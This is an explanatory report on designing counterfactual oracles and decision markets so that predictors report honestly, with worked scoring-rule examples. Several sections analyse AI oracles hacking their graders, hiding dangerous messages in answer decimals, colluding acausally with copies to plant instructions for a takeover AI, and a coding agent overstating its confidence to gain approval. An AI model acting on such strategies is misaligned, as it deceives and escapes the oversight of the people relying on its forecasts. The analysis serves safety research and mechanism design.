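In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that this assumes too much. The machine that computes the score is a physical object, and a capable system might find a way to affect it. Turner argued that making the machine hard to hack is the same problem as confining a dangerous AI, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai replied that a stored answer and a simple calculation should at least be much harder to attack than a grader who reads the answer. Christiano thought the risk depended on what training produces, since the training method does not itself push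 a system towards hacking its grader.

Dai later noticed a further problem and added a note to the post recording a change of mind. A system that minimises the true distance between its answer and the recorded outcome, rather than the number the machine displays, gains nothing by hacking the display. But it could still reduce the true distance by changing the outcome. The design needs a system that minimises the distance while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even where it is not. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Protecting the machine reduces the opportunities for manipulation but does not remove the incentive to use any that remain.

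A leak matters for a similar reason, though how much depends on what a leaked answer can do. In the earlier example, where shops order more stock when they expect a product to sell, the best report would move from 50% to about 50.6% if one hidden forecast in ten reached the shops. The change is small because the predictor has little influence on an event that is already close to even. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on oracles makes the pessimistic assumption that some messages would earn the highest possible reward if anyone read them. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and an honest answer earns 0.9 on average. If the oracle can put such a message in the last few decimal places of a number and lose only 0.0001 in accuracy, a leak in one erasure out of a thousand is enough to make it worthwhile. Rounding the answers removes those decimal places, and erasing the answer completely after scoring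 shortens the time in which it can leak.

### When other predictors are still being read

Hiding one oracle's answer does little good if people then get a forecast from somewhere else, as the investment firm did when it asked a second oracle about company 20. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers. The firm wants to know E(*F* | E₁, E₂), but it has rewarded the first oracle for estimating E(*F* | E₁).

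A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the design, suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers will also go unread. Armstrong replied that if someone asks *n* times, the oracle would be describing an event with probability *ε*ⁿ. With *ε* at 1% and three attempts, it would be describing a one-in-a-million event in which a frustrated user has just lost three answers in a row. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

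A firm can forbid its own staff to ask again, but it can't stop a competitor from running an oracle of its own. Suppose two firms forecast the profit of company 20, each with a separate lottery, and the profit responds to whichever forecast the public sees. When the first firm hides its answer, the public still reads the second firm's 99% of the time, and the reverse is also true. If each oracle allows for the other, its best answer *o* satisfies

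*o* = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives 10.39. A single counterfactual oracle would have said 6, and a forecast chosen to come true after publication would have been 10.5. Neither oracle has lied, and neither can gain by manipulating anyone, but between them they have almost recreated the self-fulfilling forecast. If the reaction of the public had several fixed points, the pair could settle near any of them.

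The assumption that an erasure leaves the world without a forecast fails here. A shared lottery, in which one draw hides both answers, fixes this, and both oracles then report 6. However, every important forecaster has to join and accept going without forecasts at the same time as its rivals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an even less direct route, in which other AI systems predict what the hidden answer would have been and people act on those predictions. A shared lottery doesn't stop that unless it also hides those predictions. The paper concludes that ignoring one predictor's output is probably not enough, and that the forecast should describe a world with no powerful AI systems.

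### When today's answer affects tomorrow's reward

An oracle that tries to minimize its loss on later questions as well as the current one can gain by misleading the people who read its answers. Suppose that a misleading forecast today would make tomorrow's event more predictable, moving its chance from 50% to 80% and the oracle's expected loss on it from 0.25 to 0.16. If the forecast differs from the oracle's honest probability by *d*, it adds *d*² to the expected loss when today's answer is scored, which happens 1% of the time. It reduces the expected loss by 0.09 when people read today's answer and tomorrow's is scored, which happens 99% × 1% of the time. The 1% cancels, so the misleading forecast lowers the oracle's total expected loss if *d* is below about 0.30. If it makes ten later events this much more predictable, almost any value of *d* gives the oracle a lower total.

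Rare scoring gives no protection here, because people read nearly every answer, and each answer can shape the questions that follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a predictor might try to affect how many questions it gets. Which direction it prefers again depends on the zero point, since it gains from more questions if an average score is above zero and from fewer if it is below.

The fix is to limit the reward to a single question, or episode. Another commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that puts the same dangerous message in every answer until somebody reads it. Armstrong replied that an oracle that maximises the reward for a single episode gains no reward from what happens afterwards. When the commenter asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would "play nice", Armstrong answered that designers choose the reward, so they can define it for one episode and train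 the system one episode at a time. This determines what the reward encourages, but Dai's commenters disagreed about whether a trained system would end up pursuing only that reward.

Bengio and colleagues propose cutting the connection earlier, through what they call consequence-invariant training. Each adjustment to the predictor depends only on a fixed set of data and the predictor's starting assumptions, and nothing that happens after people use a prediction can feed back as a reward or affect which predictor the developers keep. A counterfactual oracle that keeps learning from new erasures lacks this property, because its earlier answers have already shaped the world in which the next erasure occurs. Training on fixed data removes that influence, but it also gives up the regular new examples that Dai thought would help an oracle keep up with a changing world.

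### Coordination without influence

The hardest objection to answer came from the online forums where researchers first discussed the design. The problem it describes can arise when several oracles reason alike, even if there is no leak or weak grader and the oracles have no interest in future questions.

Suppose two firms run copies of the same oracle with separate lotteries. Each oracle forecasts a different company's profit and receives an average reward of 0.9 when it answers honestly and is scored. Either oracle could put instructions for building a powerful AI system in the last decimal places of its answer. If people followed them, that system would take control of both companies and make their profits match the oracles' forecasts, apart from those last decimal places. Including the instructions reduces accuracy by 0.0001. The table shows the first oracle's average reward when its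 answer is hidden and scored, while people still read the second oracle's answer 99% of the time.

| | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle plants the message |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | 0.9000 | 0.9990 |
| First oracle plants the message | 0.8999 | 0.9989 |

Whatever the second oracle does, the first earns 0.0001 more by being honest, because its own message can only work when people read it, and in those cases its reward is zero. But the two are copies, so the first may conclude that the other will make the same choice. If so, it expects 0.9000 if both are honest and 0.9989 if both plant messages, so it plants the message. This is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, and researchers call the resulting cooperation acausal trade because neither side affects the other.

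A commenter on *Oracle paper* argued that if an oracle assigns a higher probability to other oracles having sent a dangerous message when it sends one itself, then sending the message raises its expected reward, even though it can't change what the others have done. The formal argument for the design assumes that a hidden answer has no bearing on the outcome, but in this case the answer is evidence about the outcome even though it doesn't cause it.

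One reply is to build an oracle that counts only the effects its answer causes. Heitzig notes that an oracle's report can be treated as an outside intervention, one that carries no information about what produced it. Such an oracle compares the rewards within each column of the table and stays honest. This works if every oracle reasons the same way. It can fail if the second oracle commits first and offers a deal in which the new AI system helps the first oracle only if the first oracle also planted a message. In the right-hand column, the first oracle then earns 0.9000 for honesty and 0.9989 for planting the message, so even an oracle that considers only causes and effects would take the deal.

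In a stronger version, the oracle works out what everyone else would do if its own answer were blank, then chooses its best answer with their behaviour held fixed. A second oracle that expects a blank has no one to make a deal with, so it answers honestly, and the first oracle's best response is to answer honestly too. This reduces accuracy somewhat, because other systems may respond to the answer they expect the oracle to give. The method also fails against an oracle that has committed to the deal unconditionally. A shared lottery is simpler where it is possible. It always hides both answers together, so nobody reads the second oracle's message when the first is scored, and the right-hand column loses its advantage.

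A related objection applies even to a single oracle. Dai's list of remaining problems includes "reward takeover", in which the oracle predicts that a hostile AI system or government will control the data used to score it. If the hostile system can work out what the oracle would say without seeing the hidden answer, it can make the outcome match the answer only when that answer serves its own ends, for example by including instructions to build that system sooner. The oracle then gets its best score by giving such an answer, which people read in the 99% of cases without an erasure. Several oracles forecasting overlapping periods could pass such a message backwards from one to the next, starting from an event well beyond the range of any single forecast.

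Keeping forecasts short gives a hostile system less time to take control, and leaving gaps between the periods they cover keeps the forecasts from forming a continuous chain. Limiting the number of possible answers also helps. Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper on oracles describes a "low-bandwidth" design, which can only choose from a short list of answers its designers consider safe. An oracle that names one of 26 companies has little room to send instructions. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the limit has to apply to answers in combination, since two oracles with 32 possible answers each can together send any of 1,024 messages.

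These last scenarios require a hostile system to arise while the forecast is still open, gain control of the outcome, predict the oracle's answer, and spend effort in the world where the answer is hidden for the sake of a world where people read it. Although these conditions are demanding, the scenarios are fair objections to a design meant to be safe with an arbitrarily intelligent AI. For forecasting systems like today's, a second forecaster or a grader who has seen the answer is a far more likely source of trouble.

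### Whether an erasure makes the scored world unusual

Even without manipulation, events may unfold differently when people hide an answer. A firm that depends on its forecasts might postpone an investment when one is missing, and the oracle would then learn to forecast how companies do when investment is delayed. The firm can reduce this effect by deciding in advance what it will do without a forecast and by making such erasures routine.

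*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a deeper version of the problem, for AI models that predict what would follow from a described situation. In this case, the described situation is that people ignore a powerful predictor. People rarely do that, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and predict what such an AI would write. To fix this, the paper proposes that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain number. An unusual draw would then be enough to explain why people ignored the predictor.

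This helps only to the extent that the model's forecast treats the lottery as fair. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has rigged the lottery to always hide the answer. If a fair lottery hides the answer 1% of the time, then given that the answer is hidden, the probability of rigging rises to about 1%. The honest forecast then puts about 99% of its weight on worlds where the lottery is fair. But if a fair lottery hides only one answer in a million, the probability of rigging rises to about 99%, and the honest forecast mostly describes worlds where someone has tampered with the lottery.

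## When forecasts help choose the action, when is honesty the best report?

Forecasts help determine which condition occurs in a decision market, and also when a single forecaster advises someone who is about to choose. Suppose a television network has one free slot and two candidate shows, X and Y. It asks a forecaster how likely each show is to reach ten million viewers, airs the one with the higher forecast, and scores the forecast for that show. Nobody learns how the other show would have done. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) uses a choice of this kind as its example. The network is following what researchers call the max rule, which picks the action with the highest forecast chance of success.

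The forecaster can influence whether a show airs, but we assume for now that the forecast has no effect on how the show performs once it airs.

### Why a forecaster may prefer the worse action

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, gave the first formal analysis of this incentive. In their example, the forecaster believes that one action (show X) has a 50% chance of success and the other (show Y) has a 25% chance. The score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the logarithmic rule with a constant added.

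If the forecaster is honest, the network airs X, and the expected score is

1 + log 0.5 = 0.699.

If the forecaster reports 20% for X and 25% for Y, the network airs Y, and the expected score is

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = 0.756.

The forecaster earns more when the network airs the show that is half as likely to succeed. It lies only about X, which never airs, so checking its honest forecast for Y against Y's ratings will never reveal a problem.

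The forecaster prefers Y because its outcome is more predictable. With a 25% chance of success, Y will probably fail, while a show with a 50% chance could go either way. Boeken and colleagues rework the example with the quadratic rule and find that lying still has the better expected score, about −0.19 compared with −0.25 for honesty. They also describe a version with no official decision maker. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, a forecaster can announce a terrible jam there so that every driver takes the more predictable Route B. The forecast for Route B is then accurate, and nobody can check what would have happened on Route A.

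Changing to another familiar scoring rule doesn't help. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats success and failure alike, so that assigning 70% to the actual outcome earns the same score in either case. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both symmetric. Under a symmetric rule, an accurate forecast of 25% has the same expected score as one of 75%, and likewise for every such pair. The expected score of an accurate forecast, shown by the bowl-shaped curve described earlier, is therefore lowest at 50%, and the forecaster always prefers Y to X. This is why no symmetric rule works with the max rule, a result of Othman and Sandholm's that *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) restates.

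### What a fixed choice can and cannot reward

Othman and Sandholm proved more broadly that no scoring rule, symmetric or not, can strictly reward honesty about every action when the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the forecasts determine the choice without any randomness.

The proof uses two forecasters who both think X has a 50% chance. One thinks Y has a 25% chance and the other thinks it has a 10% chance. If either reports honestly, the network airs X, and the payment depends only on the report and on how X does. Because the forecasters agree about X, they agree on the expected payment for each of the two honest reports. If one report has a higher expected payment, both forecasters do better by giving it, even though it is dishonest for one of them. If the expected payments are equal, neither forecaster has a positive reason to be honest about Y. In both cases, honesty is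 not strictly best for both forecasters.

Every deterministic rule has such a pair of beliefs. To avoid one, the network would have to air X for at most one forecast of Y's chances, given any particular forecast of X's chances. It would then air Y for nearly every report, and the same argument would apply with the shows swapped.

A weaker goal is possible. Othman and Sandholm found a rule that leads the forecaster to get the best action chosen and to be honest about that action. If *p* is the forecast for the chosen show, the rule pays 2*p* − *p*² if the show succeeds and −*p*² if it fails. This is the ordinary quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success. If the true chance is *q*, the expected payment is

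*q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The second term penalises misreporting, as usual. The first term now rises with the chance of success, whereas in the ordinary quadratic score it rises with predictability. An honest forecaster scores 0.25 on average if X airs and at most 0.0625 if Y airs, so it no longer gains by persuading the network not to air X.

The bonus has to be at least 1 to work for every pair of actions. A bonus of 0.5 would be enough for X and Y, but with shows that had 20% and 5% chances, the forecaster's expected score would be higher for the worse show (about −0.02) than for the better one (−0.06).

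Chen and Kash extended this approach to other deterministic rules. The expected score for an accurate forecast must rank the actions in the same order as the decision maker does. For example, if the decision maker wants the action with the most predictable result, the plain quadratic score already works because the forecaster also prefers that action.

These rules, which Othman and Sandholm call quasi-strictly proper, do not ensure honest forecasts for the actions not taken. A forecaster who believes Y has a 25% chance loses nothing by reporting 1%. The network learns that X is better and how likely X is to succeed, but not how close the choice was. When there are more than two outcomes, even the forecast for the chosen action can be partly unreliable. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that a forecaster whose reports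 drive the decision can be made to report honestly only on the recommended action's expected value to the decision maker.

### Why traders push down a price they think is right

The bonus for success stops working when several people trade in a decision market. Each trader earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one, so the bonus appears in both scores and cancels, leaving the ordinary quadratic rule. Othman and Sandholm showed that traders can manipulate any market that uses the max rule in a similar way, whatever its scoring rule.

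In the market for hiring a developer, described at the start of this report, the last trader agreed with B's price of 80% but thought A's should be 70% instead of 60%. It could profit only from A's market, so it pushed B's price below 70% to get A hired. It lost no money by doing this because the manager then cancelled the bets on B.

A lone forecaster under a symmetric rule wants the most predictable action. A trader wants the action whose price was most wrong, because it is paid for improving the price. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's estimated chance of a profit is two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If it reports this, the company chooses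 wind and cancels the solar bets, so the trader earns nothing for its valuable warning. If it instead corrects the solar price and claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse choice, and the trader's expected profit is (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9 under the quadratic rule used here.

The resulting wrong prices can persist. In another of Othman and Sandholm's examples, the prices of two actions are 80% and 30%, and a trader believes the true chances are 80% and 75%. If the trader honestly raised the second price to 75%, the market would still choose the first action and the trader would earn nothing. Raising it to 81% makes the market choose the second action, for an expected profit of 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by moving the price back to 75%, because the market would then choose the first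 action and cancel the bet on the second.

Chen and Kash point out that some traders would correct such an error. Someone who believed the chances were 79% and 74% would think both prices were wrong and have a reason to correct at least one. A trader who is confident that the market will end up at the right prices, whatever they do now, also has no reason to lie, because they take the final decision as given. But this confidence is hard to justify when the last person to trade can profit by distorting the prices.

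They also suggest occasionally picking a trader at random, perhaps once an hour or once a day, and paying it its full score instead of the improvement. The bonus then no longer cancels for that trader. But the organiser has to pay for each of these offers, and all the other traders keep their usual incentives.

### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

A more complete repair is to choose the action partly by chance and adjust the payments for how likely each action was. Suppose that, once the market closes, the manager will take action *a* with probability *d*ₐ, which may depend on the final forecasts. If *s*(*p*ₐ, *o*) is an ordinary strictly proper score for the forecast *p*ₐ when the outcome is *o*, Chen and colleagues propose to pay

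*s*(*p*ₐ, *o*) / *d*ₐ

for the action the manager actually takes, and nothing for the others. This is inverse-probability weighting. The expected payment is a sum over the actions of the chance of taking each one times the expected payment if the manager takes it:

Σ *d*ₐ × (1/*d*ₐ) × E[*s*(*p*ₐ, *o*)] = Σ E[*s*(*p*ₐ, *o*)].

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total score as if the manager could take every action in parallel and score every forecast. The forecaster can still change the probabilities by misreporting, but this no longer changes its expected total. Each action contributes the expected value of a strictly proper score to that total, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly on every action, including those the manager will probably not take.

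Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will concentrate on those. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides each mark by that chance, a student's expected total is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole paper. Students then have no reason to neglect any question.

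In the developer market, suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher price 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. Without weights, an honest trader has a 10% chance of profiting from its correction to A's price, so the correction earns 0.001 on average. If the trader also lowers B's price to just under 70%, the manager hires A 90% of the time, and the correction earns 0.009 on average. The trader loses about 0.001 on average from the times the manager hires B, so lying earns about 0.008 overall, eight times as much as honesty. With weights, the honest correction to A's price earns the full 0.01 on average, but lying about B loses 0.01, so a trader that lies earns about zero overall.

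The denominator must be the probability the manager actually uses when the market closes. Chen and Kash show how honesty can fail otherwise, using a manager who takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast. Their scoring rule calculates each forecast's score as if that forecast had determined the decision, and a lone forecaster does best under it by being honest. In a market, each trader is paid the difference between its own score and the previous forecast's. If the prices are 80% and 70%, a trader who thinks both are exactly right does better by moving both to 75% than by leaving them alone. The move lowers the trader's own expected score by 0.005, but it also changes the decision, which lowers the previous forecast's expected score by 0.010. The market loses all the information about which action is better, and the next trader with the same beliefs has no reason to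 restore it.

Chen and Kash left open whether any random decision rule would give traders good incentives. The weighting formula resolved this the same year. If the old and new forecasts in this example both receive weights based on the final probabilities, the old forecast's expected score no longer depends on what the trader does, and moving both prices to 75% loses 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

### Why every action needs some chance

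The formula divides by *d*ₐ, so it works only if the decision rule gives every action a chance above zero, a property called full support. Chen and colleagues proved that no other payment formula works without it.

Suppose the manager would never hire B at some final set of prices. Suppose also that two traders agree about A's chances but disagree about B's, and both expect the market to close at those prices. Any payment they receive will depend on what happens when the manager hires A. Since they agree about that, each possible report has the same expected payment for both, and a report that is best for one is best for the other. But their honest reports differ, so no payment formula can make honesty the unique best report for both.

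The earlier argument about deterministic rules also applies to any rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability. For example, a manager who chooses at random between the top two candidates out of five still gives traders no reason to be honest about the other three.

This result has a small exception when there is only one forecaster, because its own report always sets the probabilities of the actions. For example, if each action is chosen with probability proportional to its forecast, an action is ruled out only when its forecast is exactly zero, and a suitable score still makes honesty the unique best report. Chen and colleagues show that in all such exceptions, every forecast that rules out an action is arbitrarily close to forecasts that give every action a chance. They doubt that the exception has any practical use.

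The weighting is not just one solution among many, either. Let *r* be a trader's full set of forecasts, and let *G*(*r*) be the expected payment for that set if it is honest. Then every scheme that strictly rewards honesty, and whose expected payment doesn't depend on the decision probabilities, has the form

*G*(*r*) − Σ *G*′(*r*)*r* + *G*′ₐ,ₒ(*r*)/*d*ₐ,

where *G* is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), *G*′ₐ,ₒ is its slope in the direction of the forecast for outcome *o* under action *a*, and the sum runs over all actions and outcomes. Only the last term depends on what actually happens, and it always includes the division by *d*ₐ. A designer can choose the shape of *G*, but cannot avoid the weights.

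The manager can make the chance of taking a bad action arbitrarily small, though the possible payments grow as that chance shrinks. Full support still requires the manager to commit to some chance of taking an action that is worse according to the forecasts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a commitment is hard to believe from a real manager, who would prefer to hire the faster developer every time.

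### Randomness without weights

We can use the two television shows to check whether occasionally taking the lower-rated action, which could expose any lie, is enough to keep forecasters honest. Suppose the network airs the show with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other show 10% of the time, and uses the same logarithmic score as before, without weights.

An honest forecaster's expected score is

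0.9 × 0.699 + 0.1 × 0.756 = 0.705.

To get Y aired 90% of the time, the forecaster must rate it above X. It now has a reason to keep the forecast for X from being too wrong, since X still airs 10% of the time. Its best option is to report almost the same number for both shows, with Y very slightly ahead. The best number is the overall chance that whichever show airs will succeed, which is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275. The expected score is then

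1 + 0.275 log 0.275 + 0.725 log 0.725 = 0.745.

The forecaster still scores better by lying, and the forecasts are in one way worse than under the max rule, where only the forecast for X was false. Now both are false, and they make the shows look almost equally good, though one is twice as likely to succeed as the other.

The table shows how the comparison changes as the network airs the lower-rated show more often.

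| Chance of airing the lower-rated show | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| 10% | 0.705 | 0.745 |
| 25% | 0.713 | 0.730 |
| 38% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 50% | 0.727 | 0.713 |

Honesty is the best report only if the network airs the lower-rated show at least about 38% of the time. But then the forecasts have little influence on the decision, so there is much less reason to ask for them. The impossibility result by Boeken and colleagues likewise holds even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

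With weights, a 10% chance is enough. If the network airs the higher-rated show, it divides the score by 0.9, and if it airs the other, it divides by 0.1. The expected score for honesty is then 0.699 + 0.756 = 1.455. For the lie it is

2 + 0.75 log 0.275 + 1.25 log 0.725 = 1.405.

This lie was the best one without weights. With weights, the forecaster could score slightly higher by reporting about 37.5% for both shows, but would still get only 1.425. The same comparison holds whether the chance of airing the lower-rated show is 1% or one in a million, because that chance doesn't appear in the expected scores.

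### When a lottery needs weights

The counterfactual oracle is scored very rarely, but it needs no weights because its reports don't affect the probability of an erasure. Weights matter when a report can change the probability of being scored, or the probability that one forecast is scored instead of another.

The same reasoning applies to the auditor discussed earlier, who tends to pick surprising forecasts. If the auditor knew exactly how likely each forecast was to be picked, dividing the score by that probability would remove the predictor's incentive to attract or avoid an audit. The expected reward would again equal the expected score, so adding a constant to every score would not change the best report.

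A decision maker can also avoid weights by separating the cases it scores from the cases in which it follows the forecasts. Suppose the network follows the forecasts 80% of the time and pays the forecaster nothing. In the other 20% of cases, it ignores the forecasts, tosses a coin to choose the show, and scores the forecast for the show that airs. It still airs the higher-rated show 90% of the time, as in the example above, but each forecast now has a fixed 10% chance of being scored. The honest forecaster expects 0.1 × (0.699 + 0.756) = 0.1455, and the liar who reports 27.5% for both expects 0.1405. These are the weighted expected scores divided by ten, so the honest forecaster still expects the higher score.

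This is the closest a decision problem comes to a counterfactual oracle. A lottery that the forecaster can't influence selects the cases for scoring, and the forecasts affect only the cases that aren't scored. The network must be able to tell scored cases from unscored ones, and must not let the forecasts influence the lottery.

Neither arrangement prevents a forecaster from steering the outcome. If a confident forecast in the hiring example attracts better colleagues to the project, the weights still cancel the hiring probabilities, but each remaining term is the expected score of a forecast that affects its own outcome.

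### What the guarantee assumes

The cancellation is exact only if the divisor is the true probability of airing the show. Suppose the network says it will air the lower-rated show 10% of the time and sets the weights accordingly, but does so only 5% of the time, and the forecaster knows this. An honest report then has an expected score of 1.116, while reporting about 33% for both shows, with Y just ahead, has an expected score of 1.127. The network therefore has to air each show with the probability used to set its weight, even when the draw selects a show that everyone expects to fail.

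Forecasters don't need to know in advance how likely each action is to be chosen. Chen and colleagues note that a decision maker can look at the final forecasts, choose any set of probabilities that gives every action a nonzero chance, and then score the forecasts using those probabilities. Forecasters only have to believe that the decision maker will do this.

When the action results from many people's reactions to a forecast, as with drivers choosing a route, nobody may know the probabilities. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether estimated weights can be made unbiased, meaning correct on average. They propose a different method for cases in which the same forecasts guide many similar decisions. If people take an action *n* times and a fraction *m* of those attempts succeed, the penalty per attempt for a forecast *p* is

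(*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

On average, the subtracted term equals the part of the squared error that comes from chance variation in *m*. The remainder is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecast therefore has an expected penalty of zero for every action, so the forecaster gains nothing from making people choose a more predictable one. The method needs at least two results for each action, so it can't be used for a one-off decision such as hiring a developer.

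The argument also assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral, so they care only about their expected payment. If an action has a 10% chance of being taken, the weight multiplies its score by ten. A risk-averse person values a one-in-ten chance of a large payment at less than a tenth of that payment, so they will care less about forecasts for unlikely actions than a risk-neutral person would. How the organiser implements the payments can matter for the same reason. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version in which people buy and sell contracts instead of stating probabilities. It has the same expected payments as the scoring rule version, but the spread of actual payments can differ.

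Learning systems may come closer to this assumption, since designers can train them on average scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated a group of agents that each held part of the information needed for a repeated choice. The agents saw only the results of the actions taken, and their reports were scored with strictly proper decision scoring rules. The agents learned from these scores to solve the problem together, so such scores can serve as a training signal. However, agents that learn to forecast well in a simulation may not have had the chance to discover a profitable manipulation.

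Another assumption is that each forecaster is making its only or last report. Someone who trades repeatedly can mislead other traders and profit from correcting them. Suppose A's price is 60% and a trader believes the true chance is 70%. An honest report has an expected gain of 0.01. If the trader instead lowers the price to 50%, it expects to lose 0.03. But if other traders take this as bad news about A and push the price down to 40%, the trader can then move it to 70% and expect to gain 0.09, for a net gain of 0.06. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't prevent this, because ordinary prediction markets have the same problem.

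In those ordinary markets, theorists have shown that prices eventually reflect everyone's information under certain conditions, even if traders plan ahead. Chen and colleagues explain that this also holds in a weighted decision market if traders can't use what they know about one action to predict the results of the others. If the information overlaps, as it would when the same news about energy prices affects both solar and wind, the separate markets are no longer independent, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the result still holds.

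### Forecasters who care which action is taken

The weights also assume that forecasters care about the decision only because of its effect on their scores. An engineer who wants to work with developer A has another reason to talk down B, and that reason remains even when the expected score doesn't depend on the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts of this kind, in cases where the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. It proposes compensating the expert for the loss when the decision maker takes an action the expert likes less, so that the expert is indifferent to which action is taken.

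This requires knowing how much the expert values each action. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) proves that a decision maker who asks only about beliefs cannot avoid this difficulty. If there are two kinds of expert with different preferences, and either kind might hold any belief, then payments based on outcomes can make honesty exactly optimal for both only if the decision does not depend on the reported belief. To do better, the decision maker also has to find out what the expert wants.

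The same conflict arises when an AI system must state its confidence before acting. Suppose a coding system reports how likely a change is to work, and a person approves any change with a reported chance of at least 90%. Lovén and colleagues analyse a system that is rewarded both for accurate confidence and for completing the task when it gets approval. If the true chance is 80%, reporting 90% increases the quadratic penalty by only 0.01, so the system gains by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more than 0.01 to it. If the chance of approval instead rises in direct proportion to the report, and a completed task is worth *w* times as much as one unit of the quadratic score, the best report is too high by *w*/2. With *w* = 0.1, the system overstates its confidence by five percentage points.

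In this case every report is scored, so the problem comes from a benefit that depends on approval and isn't part of the score, rather than from missing outcomes. Lovén and colleagues point out that random choices with weighted scores can't fix this when the agent has its own stake in the decision. The person can divide the score by the probability of approval, but can't do the same to the system's gain from being allowed to act.

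## What does it cost to make the scoring condition rare?

Designers want the scoring condition to be rare because they get little use out of the cases they score. When the investment firm hides an answer to score it, nobody can act on that answer. When a manager hires by lot, the worse developer sometimes gets the job. If the firm scores 1% of answers, it gives up the use of one in 100, and at 0.1% it gives up one in 1,000. Under a fair lottery, or with properly weighted scores, the predictor does best by reporting honestly at any scoring rate above zero, so the firm seems to have reason to choose the lowest rate it can arrange.

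But this assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score and that the organiser can make payments of any size. Both assumptions become harder to satisfy as scoring becomes rarer.

### Small outside interests become decisive

Suppose a lie would cost the forecaster *d* in expected score if the firm scores the forecast, and would bring it a benefit *b* from some other source if people read the forecast instead. If *ε* is the chance of scoring, honesty is better only if

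*εd* > (1 − *ε*)*b*.

With *ε* = 0.001 and a penalty of *d* = 0.1, an outside gain of about 0.0001, a thousandth of the penalty, is enough to make lying worthwhile. Under the quadratic rule, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 32 percentage points.

If the benefit of a lie is proportional to its size, a forecaster always gains by lying somewhat, and the best lie gets larger as scoring becomes rarer. Suppose a forecaster gains 0.001 for overstating a probability by 100 percentage points, and proportionally less for smaller exaggerations. If the firm scores a fraction *ε* of forecasts, the forecaster's best report is too high by (1 − *ε*) × 0.001/(2*ε*). That is about half a percentage point if the firm scores 10% of forecasts, 5 points at 1% and 50 points at 0.1%.

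An oracle that cares only about its score on the current question gains nothing when it isn't scored, so the scoring rate doesn't matter to it. The rate also doesn't matter to the oracle in the earlier example that wants an easier question tomorrow, because that benefit depends on being scored too. The rate does matter to a system that also earns approval ratings from the people who read its answers, because it collects those ratings 99.9% of the time.

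Dividing each score by *ε* offsets the rarity of scoring. Lying is then worthwhile only if *d* > (1 − *ε*)*b*, which requires an outside gain of about 0.1. But at *ε* = 0.001, each score is a thousand times larger. This rescaling helps only when the score competes with some other reward, because for an AI system trained only on the score, it just changes the units.

The organiser can also try to cancel the outside interest directly. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if rain is likely and in the park otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback of, say, $500 if the mayor books the hall. The mayor can deduct $500 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony is in the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing by exaggerating the chance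 of rain, but might prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor books the hall anyway. To be sure of getting a forecast, the mayor may have to pay $500 on top of the ordinary score whenever the ceremony is in the park.

Boutilier shows that the forecaster can gain at most *δ* by lying if the mayor knows the forecaster's benefit from each decision only to within a range of width *δ* and always deducts the midpoint. If every forecast is scored with the quadratic rule, a lie of size *x* lowers the expected score by *x*², so a worthwhile lie can be no larger than √*δ*, which is one percentage point for *δ* = 0.0001. If the mayor makes the deduction every time but scores only a fraction *ε* of forecasts, the limit rises to √(*δ*/*ε*). For the same *δ*, that is 10 percentage points at a scoring rate of 1% and 32 at 0.1%, so an estimate of the benefit that is good enough under regular scoring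 can be nearly useless under rare scoring.

Boutilier also points out that a lie harms the mayor only if it changes the decision. The scoring rule therefore needs heavy penalties only for errors near the chance of rain at which the mayor would switch venues. This makes better use of a limited budget, but someone has to know where that point is.

### Larger payments and noisier scores

The weights also mean that the organiser must be able to cover rare large payments, even though the average payment stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market that strictly rewards honesty has no limit on its worst-case loss if the probability of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero.

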